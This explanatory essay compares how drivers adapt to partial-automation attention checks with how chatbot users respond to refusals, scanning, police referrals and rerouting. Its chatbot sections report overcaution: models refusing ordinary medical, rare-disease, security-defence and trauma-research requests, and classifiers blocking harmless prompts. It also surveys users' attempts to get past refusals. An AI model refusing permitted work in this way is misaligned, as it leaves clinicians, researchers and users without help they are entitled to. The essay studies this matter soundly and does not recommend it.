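Regulators now face a similar problem with drivers' attention. Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) reports that transport specialists consider misuse of driver-assistance systems and distraction by in-car features to be bigger risks than mechanical faults.

Partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Volvo's Pilot Assist, keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over, because these systems have trouble with many common road features, according to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by car insurers. On easy stretches, the automation does most of the work, which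 leaves the driver bored and tempted to do something else, but the driver may then have to take over within seconds.

Carmakers check attention in several ways. A torque sensor in the steering column or wheel measures turning force, so it can miss an attentive driver whose hands are still, and a distracted driver can satisfy it with a nudge. A touch sensor detects a still hand, but not whether the driver is looking at a phone. A cabin camera tracks the eyes or head, so the driver has to face the road. That is much closer to what safety requires, though Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no system on the market can detect what a driver is thinking. The camera also observes far more about the driver than a wheel sensor does.

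### A month with attention reminders

Mueller and colleagues, from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied 14 people who had never used partial automation and who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot relied on a torque sensor. When the sensor registered too little force, the central screen showed a silent message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, alarms followed, and eventually the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

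The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, only 72 of which escalated beyond the silent message. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of silent reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated ones fell by 64%. Drivers' lapses had become shorter but more frequent, as they learned how long they could leave the wheel alone before the alarms started. In the seconds around a silent reminder, they also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, and the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The study did not measure how this affected the risk of a crash.

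Many reminders were false alarms by Tesla's own standard, which required hands on the wheel. In about half of the silent reminders with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. The share fell from 80% in the first week to 43% in the fourth. The early false alarms may have taught drivers that holding the wheel did not prevent reminders but nudging it always ended them. The study cannot confirm this, because the drivers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car.

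The reminders were meant to keep drivers watching the road, but they also drew drivers' eyes to the screen, which is a serious flaw. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a silent reminder and 56% of the time during it.

Four drivers caused all 16 Autopilot lockouts, and one of them caused 12. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that lockouts deter serious misuse. That is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from one driver, and three of the four drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on after a lockout.

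A second IIHS study used Volvo's system, which also relied on torque sensors. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, analysed 8,619.5 highway miles by 29 people who each had a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The table shows the share of time they spent on distractions such as eating, grooming or handling a phone.

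| Group | Unaided, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Unaided, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: original software | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B: improved lane centring | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C: improved lane centring and more urgent warnings | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the second half of the month they were more distracted with it. Group C had the most urgent warnings and was the most distracted throughout. The warnings may not be the cause, because these drivers spent more than twice as long on the highway as either of the other groups, and their training had emphasised the system's benefits. The last figure for group B is especially uncertain, since it comes from little more than half an hour of driving with Pilot Assist.

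The two studies show drivers adapting to what the car measured, and most of them had no need to switch anything off. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that drivers who learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do that.

### The Autopilot recall

Some drivers wanted to get rid of the reminders. In 2018 NHTSA told a company to stop selling a device marketed as reducing Autopilot's "nag". According to NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY*, the device's main function was to disable the hands-on-wheel check. The marketing suggests that the warnings annoyed buyers, but the agency did not say how many people had bought the device.

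Drivers also crashed while inattentive without using such a device. For an investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that the system was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) excludes 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and these 211 crashes killed 14 people.

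Investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these frontal crashes. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it. Vehicle data showed how the driver responded in 135 incidents, and 82% of those drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet the drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing engagement.

One of the cars hit a young person getting off a school bus in North Carolina in 2023. Unlike people who modify their own insulin pumps, distracted drivers put others at risk, and they get no regular readings to warn them that something is going wrong.

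NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for pairing a "weak driver engagement system" with software that drivers could use with few restrictions. It also found that when drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its own steering off. Other carmakers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed. Tesla's design therefore hindered the driver involvement it was supposed to encourage.

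The crash review does not show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. Tesla mostly received data from crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar equipment, so nobody knew the true rate.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update made drivers prove their attention more often in some situations, enlarged the alerts on two models and suspended drivers from Autopilot for a week after repeated violations. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that almost 99% of the vehicles had received the update by January 2026. That is an excellent rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure whether drivers pay attention.

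NHTSA had doubts about the update within months. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which opened a follow-up inquiry that April, cites 20 crashes in updated cars. Owners had to opt in to one part of the remedy, a setting intended to make it clearer when automated steering had stopped, and could easily reverse it. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), preliminary tests found no difference in the timing of warnings before and after the update when the cabin camera could not see the driver. One cannot tell from the 20 crashes whether the update made driving safer without knowing how far the updated cars had travelled, which NHTSA asked Tesla to disclose.

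### Europe's distraction warnings

The European Union requires distraction warnings even in cars with no automated driving. The requirement applied to new vehicle types from July 2024, and the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) confirms that it applies to all new cars and vans from 7 July 2026.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023) sets out the technical rules. At 50 km/h or more, the system must warn drivers who look down for 3.5 seconds, for example at their lap or a low screen. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers nearly 50 metres in that time. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. Difficult conditions can extend either limit by up to 1.5 seconds.

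The EU rules also prohibit the system from identifying the driver, and allow it to continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, within a closed loop. They deny third parties access to the data and require its deletion immediately after processing. Contextual integrity would predict that drivers resist such a camera much less than one that sends footage to an insurer, provided they believe the rules are being followed. The law does not explicitly require a camera, but the fire-service association CTIF notes that most systems use one, and The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* calls the camera the most contentious part of the new rules.

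Drivers can turn off the warnings, but these come back on the next time the car starts. Manufacturers may choose whether the control turns off the whole system or only the warnings. In some cars, a driver who objects to the camera may therefore be able to turn off its warnings but not the camera itself.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023) acknowledges the "relative market immaturity" of the technology and for now covers only long visual distraction. The European Commission plans further requirements by July 2027 that would take account of intermittent distraction. The Tesla study suggests that intermittent distraction matters, because its drivers moved towards shorter, more frequent lapses.

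### Annoyance, false alarms and the camera

Estimates of how many people switch off these systems vary widely. The British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 1,584 UK car owners in January 2025 and found that 32% turned off attention or drowsiness monitoring at least some of the time. In a survey that the British road safety charity Brake published in *Choosing a new vehicle*, 7.4% said they had switched off a drowsiness warning. The second survey asked about a narrower feature, and some respondents may not have had it in their cars.

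American drivers seem more tolerant of at least one camera system. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 owners of Subarus with a camera that can monitor drivers even when they are not using automation. Of these owners, 87% kept it on for most or all of their drives. According to IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system*, the few who had turned it off in their settings complained that the alerts were annoying and too frequent.

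An accurate alert can still be annoying, so these complaints do not prove that the system made mistakes. However, The Autopian reports that some monitors do work badly when drivers wear sunglasses. It also criticises the Volvo EX30, in which using the touchscreen to turn off a heated seat is likely to set off a warning. That warning is not really a false alarm, because the driver is looking away from the road. The carmaker caused the problem by putting the control on a screen, and a more accurate camera would not fix it.

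False alarms also give drivers a reason to distrust the system, as they did with the home sensors. Collision Repair Mag's *Safety Switch* describes an Australian survey of more than 500 drivers, 20% of whom had turned off driver aids. Of those, nearly half said the aids made them anxious or distracted, and 41% did not trust the aids to work properly. The survey covered features such as lane keeping and automatic braking, so the proportions may differ for attention monitors.

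None of these reported reasons is an objection to being filmed. Drivers also bought devices to silence torque sensors, which don't film anyone, and most Subaru owners leave the camera on. This suggests that filming is seldom the main reason drivers switch off a monitor. However, people who strongly object to cameras may have avoided buying a Subaru with one. Buyers of new cars in the EU now have much less opportunity to avoid cameras, so surveys there could better show how much the camera itself matters.

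There is a good argument for accepting cameras, the more intrusive device. Torque sensors protect drivers' privacy better, but they allowed distracted people to keep using Autopilot until they crashed. It is harder to pass a camera's check without looking at the road. The European Commission cites an estimate that distraction causes between 10% and 30% of crashes in Europe, so even a modest improvement could save many lives. A camera that some drivers switch off might still prevent more crashes than a torque sensor that stays on but misses most distraction. None of these studies compares crash rates under the two kinds of monitoring, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

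Drivers could also learn a camera's time limits, just as they learned Autopilot's. Mueller and colleagues suggest that systems could respond sooner to drivers who repeatedly trigger reminders. This would make it harder to fit distractions between warnings, but the car would have to track more of the driver's behaviour. The European rules already allow warnings to adapt to a driver's earlier behaviour, within the same limits on storing data.

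## Chatbot users who push past refusals

A chatbot user who is refused can ask again or open a rival product as easily as a Tesla driver could nudge the wheel to satisfy Autopilot's attention check.

### How refusals arise

To train a chatbot to refuse risky requests, developers have people or other AI models rate its answers to such requests, then adjust the model to give more of the answers that score well. Many also run classifiers, separate programs that check a message before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. A written policy sets out which topics the training and classifiers should cover.

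Users often cannot tell whether the model or a separate classifier has stopped them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of 7,664 prompts on several recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals, and a classifier stopped another 794 prompts before the model received them. Better judgement in the model could therefore have prevented only about half of the refusals.

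Models and classifiers both judge mainly by the text they receive. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that identical wording cannot reveal different intentions. The problem is acute in computer security. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how a piece of malicious software stays on a computer. A defender needs the answer to remove the software and an attacker needs it to write some, and both may ask in the same words.

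Even an accurate classifier will stop mostly honest people if few users mean harm. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 dangerous-sounding requests is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 such requests, it would block 99 malicious ones and 4,995 harmless ones, or about 50 harmless requests for every malicious one. If it wrongly blocked only 1%, it would still block about ten harmless requests for every malicious one.

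### Harmless requests that still meet refusals

Current models make few mistakes on the older tests of over-refusal. XSTest, from 2023, consists largely of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the models in the September 2026 test refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of its prompts. On FalseReject, a newer and harder collection of harmless prompts, they refused between 15.2% and 45.2%. These rates don't measure how often models refuse in ordinary conversation, because the prompts are meant to provoke mistakes.

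These figures also leave out prompts that a classifier blocked. The classifier in front of Opus 5 blocked 517 of the 5,914 prompts labeled harmless, or nearly 9%. A developer could therefore report an excellent score for the model while the classifier kept blocking users' harmless prompts.

A model that answered every request would have the lowest possible refusal rate, so a low rate does not prove good judgement. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on 141 biology research prompts, therefore adds 15 requests that a well-designed model should refuse.

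The strongest recent evidence of over-refusal comes from medicine. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested the model, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on eight sets of medical questions. The table shows the six sets on which it refused a substantial share of the questions.

| Question set | Questions | Fable 5's refusal rate |
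|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA (research literature) | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams, text) | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams, images) | 400 | 8.0% |
| PathVQA (images of tissue) | 171 | 41.5% |
| RareBench (diagnosis of rare diseases) | 1,122 | 99.4% |

Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any text-only set. Difficulty does not explain the gap on the licensing exam, because all three of these models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong.

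RareBench tests whether a model can identify the most likely diagnoses from a list of a patient's symptoms. Fable 5 refused nearly all the cases involving metabolic diseases that children are born with. It answered two cases of Marfan syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, but refused a third. The prompt described the model as assisting a specialist physician, but with neutral wording Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of the cases it had refused before. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model from the same company, refused none of the RareBench cases and ranked the correct disease first in 27.4% of them. Fable 5's refusals therefore cannot have kept much basic diagnostic information from anyone.

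Okonkwo and colleagues sent exam questions through a programming interface, so their study shows what a clinician might have encountered but not how clinicians responded. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had said that Opus 4.8 would answer when the safeguards were triggered, but they saw no sign of this in any of their 1,945 refusals. Anthropic's own app may have handled the same questions differently.

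Anthropic also acknowledged at launch that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is compatible with a refusal rate of 99.4% on RareBench because most people never ask about inherited metabolic disease, but the average would be meaningless for a specialist in the subject. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but continued to bar virology and toxicology work that could also be used to cause harm. The rates in the table are therefore probably much too high for the model after that change.

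Campbell and colleagues studied 2,390 requests that student teams had made during a national computer defence competition in the United States. The students were defending live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 43.8% for requests about hardening a system, which means closing its weak points before an attack, and zero for requests about reading system logs.

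Users who said they had permission for the work were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for everyone else. A comparison on the same tasks suggests that the statement itself partly caused the difference, though people may also mention permission mainly when a request is sensitive. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to distrust the claim because attackers often make it. Honest users who are refused after explaining themselves have little reason to explain next time.

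The 12.2% figure is rough. Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by searching for typical phrases and counted vague answers as refusals. In the September 2026 test, a similar method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered.

Researchers outside medicine and security have the same trouble. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) describes an attempt to use language models to find themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. Although the researchers had explained their role, the models refused 44% of the requests on average, most often because they classed the survivors' accounts as too graphic. The models also refused passages about race and sexual activity, topics that were central to the original study. A researcher who accepted those refusals would have lost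 much of what the survivors had said.

### How many people try again

The best evidence on how often people push past refusals comes from Grosse and Ebert's *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 UK adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 used a chatbot at least weekly and 1,043 completed the main questionnaire. Grosse and Ebert then removed people who had rushed, failed an attention check or said they didn't use chatbots after all, which left 906.

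Asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused an answer or a task, 351 people said yes. Those people were then asked whether they had ever tried to get the output anyway. Of the 338 who answered yes or no, 231 had tried, 114 of them once and 117 several times. The paper describes these 231 people both as "a fourth" of users and as 28%, because it divides by different totals.

| Group | People | Share who had tried |
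|---|---|---|
| All the weekly users analysed | 906 | 25.5% |
| Those with a reported answer about whether a chatbot had refused | 834 | 27.7% |
| Those who had met a refusal and answered the follow-up | 338 | 68.3% |

The last row matters most here because it covers only people who have met a refusal. About two in three of them tried at least once to get the output anyway.

However, the question covered both people who patiently rephrased a request and people who set out to defeat the safeguard, and the answers don't show whether they succeeded. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may often be a better description than jailbreaking. People also had to remember the refusal and recognise it as deliberate. Chatbots have changed a great deal since mid-2024, so the share could now be higher or lower.

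When asked for their motives, 129 people said they were exploring the chatbot's abilities or boundaries, 121 said they wanted entertainment and 120 said they wanted particular information. These numbers add up to more than 231 because 103 people gave two or three reasons. A jailbreak attempt is a weak sign of malice because people make them for reasons like these.

The number of need-driven jailbreak attempts is unknown because the survey had no question about what information people wanted or why they wanted it. The 120 information-seekers could include someone who wanted to defraud a pensioner, and some people with legitimate needs had other motives. One respondent was writing a book with a chatbot's help and had reached a gory scene. Another knew that the chatbot had misinterpreted the request and that "I was doing nothing wrong".

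A November 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues came closer to asking about legitimate need. Of the 95 people they surveyed, 66.3% said that a chatbot had refused a request they considered legitimate. In the British survey, only 42% of those with a reported answer had met any refusal. The sample in the Xu paper was small, and the paper doesn't explain how respondents were found, so the higher figure doesn't show that over-refusal has become more common. The respondents were also judging their own requests, and few people consider their own purposes illegitimate.

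### Feeling misjudged and watched

Refusals can affect people most when they ask for support. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people in the United States, of whom 32 used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 were mental-health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

One user, chatting about getting older, mentioned that a single drink now made him tired. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He had not asked for medical advice and found the reply patronising. It also made him uneasy about what would happen to what he had disclosed, because the chatbot no longer seemed to be on his side. He described "a subtext of privacy and lack of anonymity".

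The refusal changed his idea of who was listening, from a sympathetic companion to a company protecting itself, though the chatbot had learned nothing more about him. Contextual integrity explains this well, because he had shared the information on terms that no longer seemed to hold. His suspicion is better founded when companies scan conversations or reroute them to another model.

Another user, who discussed spiritual matters with ChatGPT, asked about ritual uses of a prayer and was told that it could not break curses. This user found such replies insulting and thought they reflected Western assumptions about religion. A third user felt ashamed the first time a chatbot refused her request. She still preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because with a refusal she could tell what was happening.

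The professionals viewed refusals somewhat more favorably. They rated examples of refusals an average of 4.07 on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, compared with the users' 3.64. Both averages are close to the middle of the scale, and ratings within each group varied far more than the averages differed. The two groups also rated different mixes of examples, most of which came from complaints in the news and on Reddit. In interviews, the professionals said a chatbot's response to someone in crisis was too unpredictable, so they generally wanted it to refer the person to human help, even though one of them said that just giving out a crisis number could feel like "the AI is hanging up on them".

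One user was angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped talking to him and told him to seek help, but looking back he thought it "did the right thing" and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. The same advice was less useful to others. One woman avoided the national crisis line because she feared a call could bring the police to her door. Another user accepted that the response was only a safety precaution but still felt that nobody could help.

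After a refusal, the people Tang and colleagues interviewed mostly accepted it, resigned themselves to it or went elsewhere. The user who had asked about prayer moved to Google's Gemini, which was less probing but offered some guidance. A company that looks only for jailbreaking would miss all of these people. Users who switch chatbots may lose little protection if the new one has similar safeguards, but a great deal if it has none. Six interviews are too few to show which is more common.

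### Kinds of refusal

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people mind some refusals less than others. Their 480 participants, all in the United States, each read and rated eight exchanges with a chatbot, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Before each exchange, participants read a motive to adopt. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to turn against a particular group. The researchers worded each question to look innocent whatever the motive.

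| Response | What the chatbot does | Participants' reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines and says nothing more | The worst |
| Explanation | Declines and gives a reason | Better, especially for openness |
| Redirection | Declines and offers something related and safer | Better than a direct refusal |
| Partial compliance | Gives vague, general information without saying that it is holding anything back | The best of the four refusals, with less than half the negative effect of a direct one |
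| Full compliance | Answers completely | The best overall |

Participants' ratings were almost the same whatever motive they adopted, and they preferred a complete answer even when they were supposed to be planning something malicious. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to which requests a chatbot should refuse, though it may still be useful for choosing between ways of refusing.

Partial compliance works by concealing the refusal, so a person with a real need may mistake a vague answer for a complete one and stop looking. These ratings could not reveal that drawback, which would matter far more to someone asking whether two medicines are safe together than to someone asking for a joke. Participants liked redirection less, and it declines openly, so the concealment may be part of the appeal of partial compliance. Participants were also acting out motives the researchers had assigned,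 and they could not reply to the chatbot or try again, so the experiment does not show whether the refusals that annoy people least also lead to fewer jailbreak attempts.

Chatbots currently tend to sound judgemental when they refuse requests. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and analysed how they declined. About 70% of the refusals gave ethical reasons, and only 6% cited the company's rules. No model hedged, and recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic had almost stopped apologising. Even when the subject was suicide or self-harm, around 40% of refusals described the request as wrong.

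Much of that disapproval was deserved, since the requests were harmful. But when a model misclassifies an innocent request as harmful, the user may well get the same reproach. Reactance theory suggests that this would make people more determined to get an answer, though Li and colleagues studied only the models' words, not how people responded to them. One user Tang and colleagues interviewed liked the companion app Replika's message that it is still learning to talk about a topic. That wording avoids blaming the user, but it would be misleading if the company had decided to block the topic.

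### Why a chatbot might refuse firmly

The simplest argument for firm refusals is that a chatbot usually cannot check what people say about themselves. A nurse who overrides a medication scanner has a badge and an employer, whereas anyone can tell a chatbot that they are a nurse. If stating a profession were enough to get an answer, people who meant harm would state one. There was therefore some justification for the distrust shown by the models that Campbell and colleagues tested, even though it penalised honest students.

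Some of the harm would also fall on other people. An adult who asks a chatbot about the dangers of a drug may be risking only their own health, like the people who modified their insulin pumps, but someone who used a chatbot's help to commit fraud or attack a hospital's computers would be harming others.

A jailbreaking method that someone finds for a good reason can also spread, and once it is public, it works equally well for people with bad reasons. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a single jailbreaking technique had prompted the United States to impose export controls, and that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. People who jailbreak out of need and share their methods can therefore increase the danger to others and bring stricter safeguards on themselves.

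These arguments are strongest for the gravest harms. In the illustration above, the classifier blocked 50 honest requests for every malicious one. That may be justified if the malicious request could help someone make a biological weapon. But 50 is far too many when the questions are about a child's metabolic disease, where there is little harm to prevent and the delay may itself be harmful.

The people Xu and colleagues surveyed also judged requests differently depending on the topic. They were reminded that refusing could fail honest users and that answering could help malicious ones, and then considered seven requests, most of which came with an innocent purpose.

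| Request | Would answer | Unsure | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How scammers get personal data, to prevent a leak | 56.9% | 28.4% | 14.7% |
| Common scams, to check whether parents have fallen for one | 53.7% | 32.6% | 13.7% |
| Signs of emotional manipulation by another person | 49.5% | 37.9% | 12.6% |
| How a burglary in the news happened | 47.4% | 29.5% | 23.1% |
| How hackers broke into a website in the news | 23.2% | 42.1% | 34.7% |
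| How someone reportedly made a bomb at a school | 12.6% | 21.1% | 66.3% |
| Which pornographic sites a parent should block | 9.5% | 17.9% | 72.6% |

The last answer is surprising, because the parent's purpose is protective and the list would hardly endanger anyone. Respondents may have reacted to the subject more than to the risk, which is the same mistake they complain chatbots make. Respondents also disagreed about every request, so no refusal policy would satisfy everyone.

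### Questions, safer answers and vetted access

Several of the users Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant when it was unsure. One was the man who had mentioned his drinking. A single question would have established that he was talking about age and did not want a diagnosis. The professionals described asking such questions more carefully in their own work. When a client mentions suicide, they ask in turn about a plan, the means to carry it out and past attempts, and they become more concerned with each worrying answer. One said a clinician whose client wanted to find methamphetamine would ask what the person hoped to get from it.

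Questions from the chatbot help most when it has misunderstood an honest person. They are little use against a liar, who can lie again in reply. They also take effort to answer, and someone in distress may feel interrogated.

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose that chatbots limit emotional conversations gradually instead of cutting them off. The chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis arose. If it later had to restrict the conversation, it would acknowledge the person's feelings, attribute the limit to its own design and offer several ways to get help. Ni and Yang borrow these steps from counselling, where ending therapy without warning counts as abandonment. They present the proposal as a hypothesis and have not tested whether it reduces distress or keeps people from looking for another chatbot.

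Developers can also aim for what researchers call safe completions, which address the need behind a request but leave out the harmful details. A person who asks how a scam works could learn its warning signs and what to do after falling for it, but not get a script for carrying it out. With a safe completion, unlike partial compliance as Zheng and colleagues define it, the chatbot can openly tell the user that something is missing. A major advantage is that the answer doesn't depend on guessing who is asking, because it should be safe for anyone.

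In the study by Li and colleagues, 55% of refusals already offered help with something else, and 39% supplied an alternative. Li and colleagues did not assess the quality of those alternatives. A generic paragraph on online safety would count as an alternative, although it might leave the user's question unanswered and give them no less reason to try again.

Safe completions are less useful to people who need the dangerous details. An analyst removing malicious software has to know how it works, and a virologist needs more than general information about viruses. A company can check these users' credentials outside the conversation and then relax the safeguards for them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) announced two versions of the same model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations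 doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes.

Vetted access is the best reply to the objection that a chatbot cannot verify a claimed need, because the chatbot no longer has to. It resembles the FDA's clearance of Tidepool Loop, which gave people with diabetes an approved way to get what they had been building for themselves. Whether vetted access reduces jailbreaking is still unknown. That would depend partly on how long approval takes, since a security team responding to an attack cannot wait. A vetted user could also misuse the model or lose control of an account, so the company still has to watch for abuse.

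The programmes are also for organisations, so they do not cover a novelist writing a gory scene, a student defending a practice network alone at home or the parent of a child with a rare disease. Companies could extend verification to individuals, but people with the most private questions might be the least willing to prove who they are. Someone who wants to know whether a partner's behaviour amounts to abuse may prefer to reword the question until a chatbot answers.

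## Chatbot users whose conversations are scanned, rerouted or tied to an identity

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a partner's behaviour amounts to abuse may also care who else finds out. The company might scan the conversation, have an employee read it, route it to a different model or estimate the user's age. Unlike a refusal, these measures are mostly hidden from the user, so people tend to learn of them from the news, other users or a reply that suddenly sounds different.

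### Who sees what

The best-documented example is OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that software scans what users write and how they behave for signs of violence and other breaches of the company's rules. The tools include classifiers, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. Trained staff read whatever the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation, and look for patterns in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. Banned users can appeal.

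OpenAI notifies the police when it believes a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk to other people, even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a time. In August 2025, however, it said it was not referring users who might harm themselves to the police, out of respect for their privacy. By April 2026 it was planning to let adults name a trusted contact it could notify if they seemed to need support.

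| Oversight | What sets it off | Who learns something |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning and review | Signs of violence or other rule-breaking | Software, then trained staff if it flags the conversation |
| Police referral | Staff see an imminent, credible risk to others | The police |
| Notice to a parent | Signs of acute distress in a teenager with a linked account | The parent, who learns of the concern but cannot read the chats |
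| Switching models | A sensitive or emotional message | No other person, but a different model writes the reply |
| Age estimation | Signals that the user may be under 18 | Software, then an outside company if an adult contests the estimate |

According to the theory of contextual integrity, users should object most to having their conversations referred to the police, which takes their words furthest from the setting where they wrote them. They should object least to being switched to another model, which shows their words to nobody new. But switching models set off a protest that lasted for months, so loss of privacy probably doesn't fully explain users' objections.

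### Reports to the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or how many conversations it had examined. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how often it reports someone harmless.

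OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. OpenAI now seems to volunteer information to the police more often than governments ask to read chats, although one request may cover several people. Both numbers are far smaller than the 126,597 reports about child exploitation that the company sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house, in the same six months.

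OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as evidence. One was about a farmer in Brazil, aged 36, whose chats over about two months allegedly included plans to murder his son, who was eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators had less context than OpenAI's own reviewers and could not tell how the chatbot had shaped the conversation.

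A second company, Anthropic, drew similar attention in October 2026, when deputies in Florida arrested a woman who had allegedly threatened in a chat with Claude to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, reported that Anthropic had flagged the chat to the police. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) said that, according to the arrest report, the chat was flagged automatically and then reviewed by a human, but that Anthropic had not confirmed the case. According to the headline, the woman had treated Claude like a diary.

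When OpenAI's policy on reporting threats attracted attention in 2025, Al-Sibai described people as "incensed". Their shock is understandable, since people who use a chatbot like a diary don't expect anyone else to read it. But in many American states, a therapist who hears a credible threat may warn the police or the intended victim, and sometimes has to. Users may be surprised mainly because they didn't know that the familiar norm of reporting serious threats applied to chatbots. Al-Sibai's description is evidence of anger, but it doesn't show that anyone changed what they wrote or stopped using ChatGPT.

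### Rerouted conversations

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with "signs of acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

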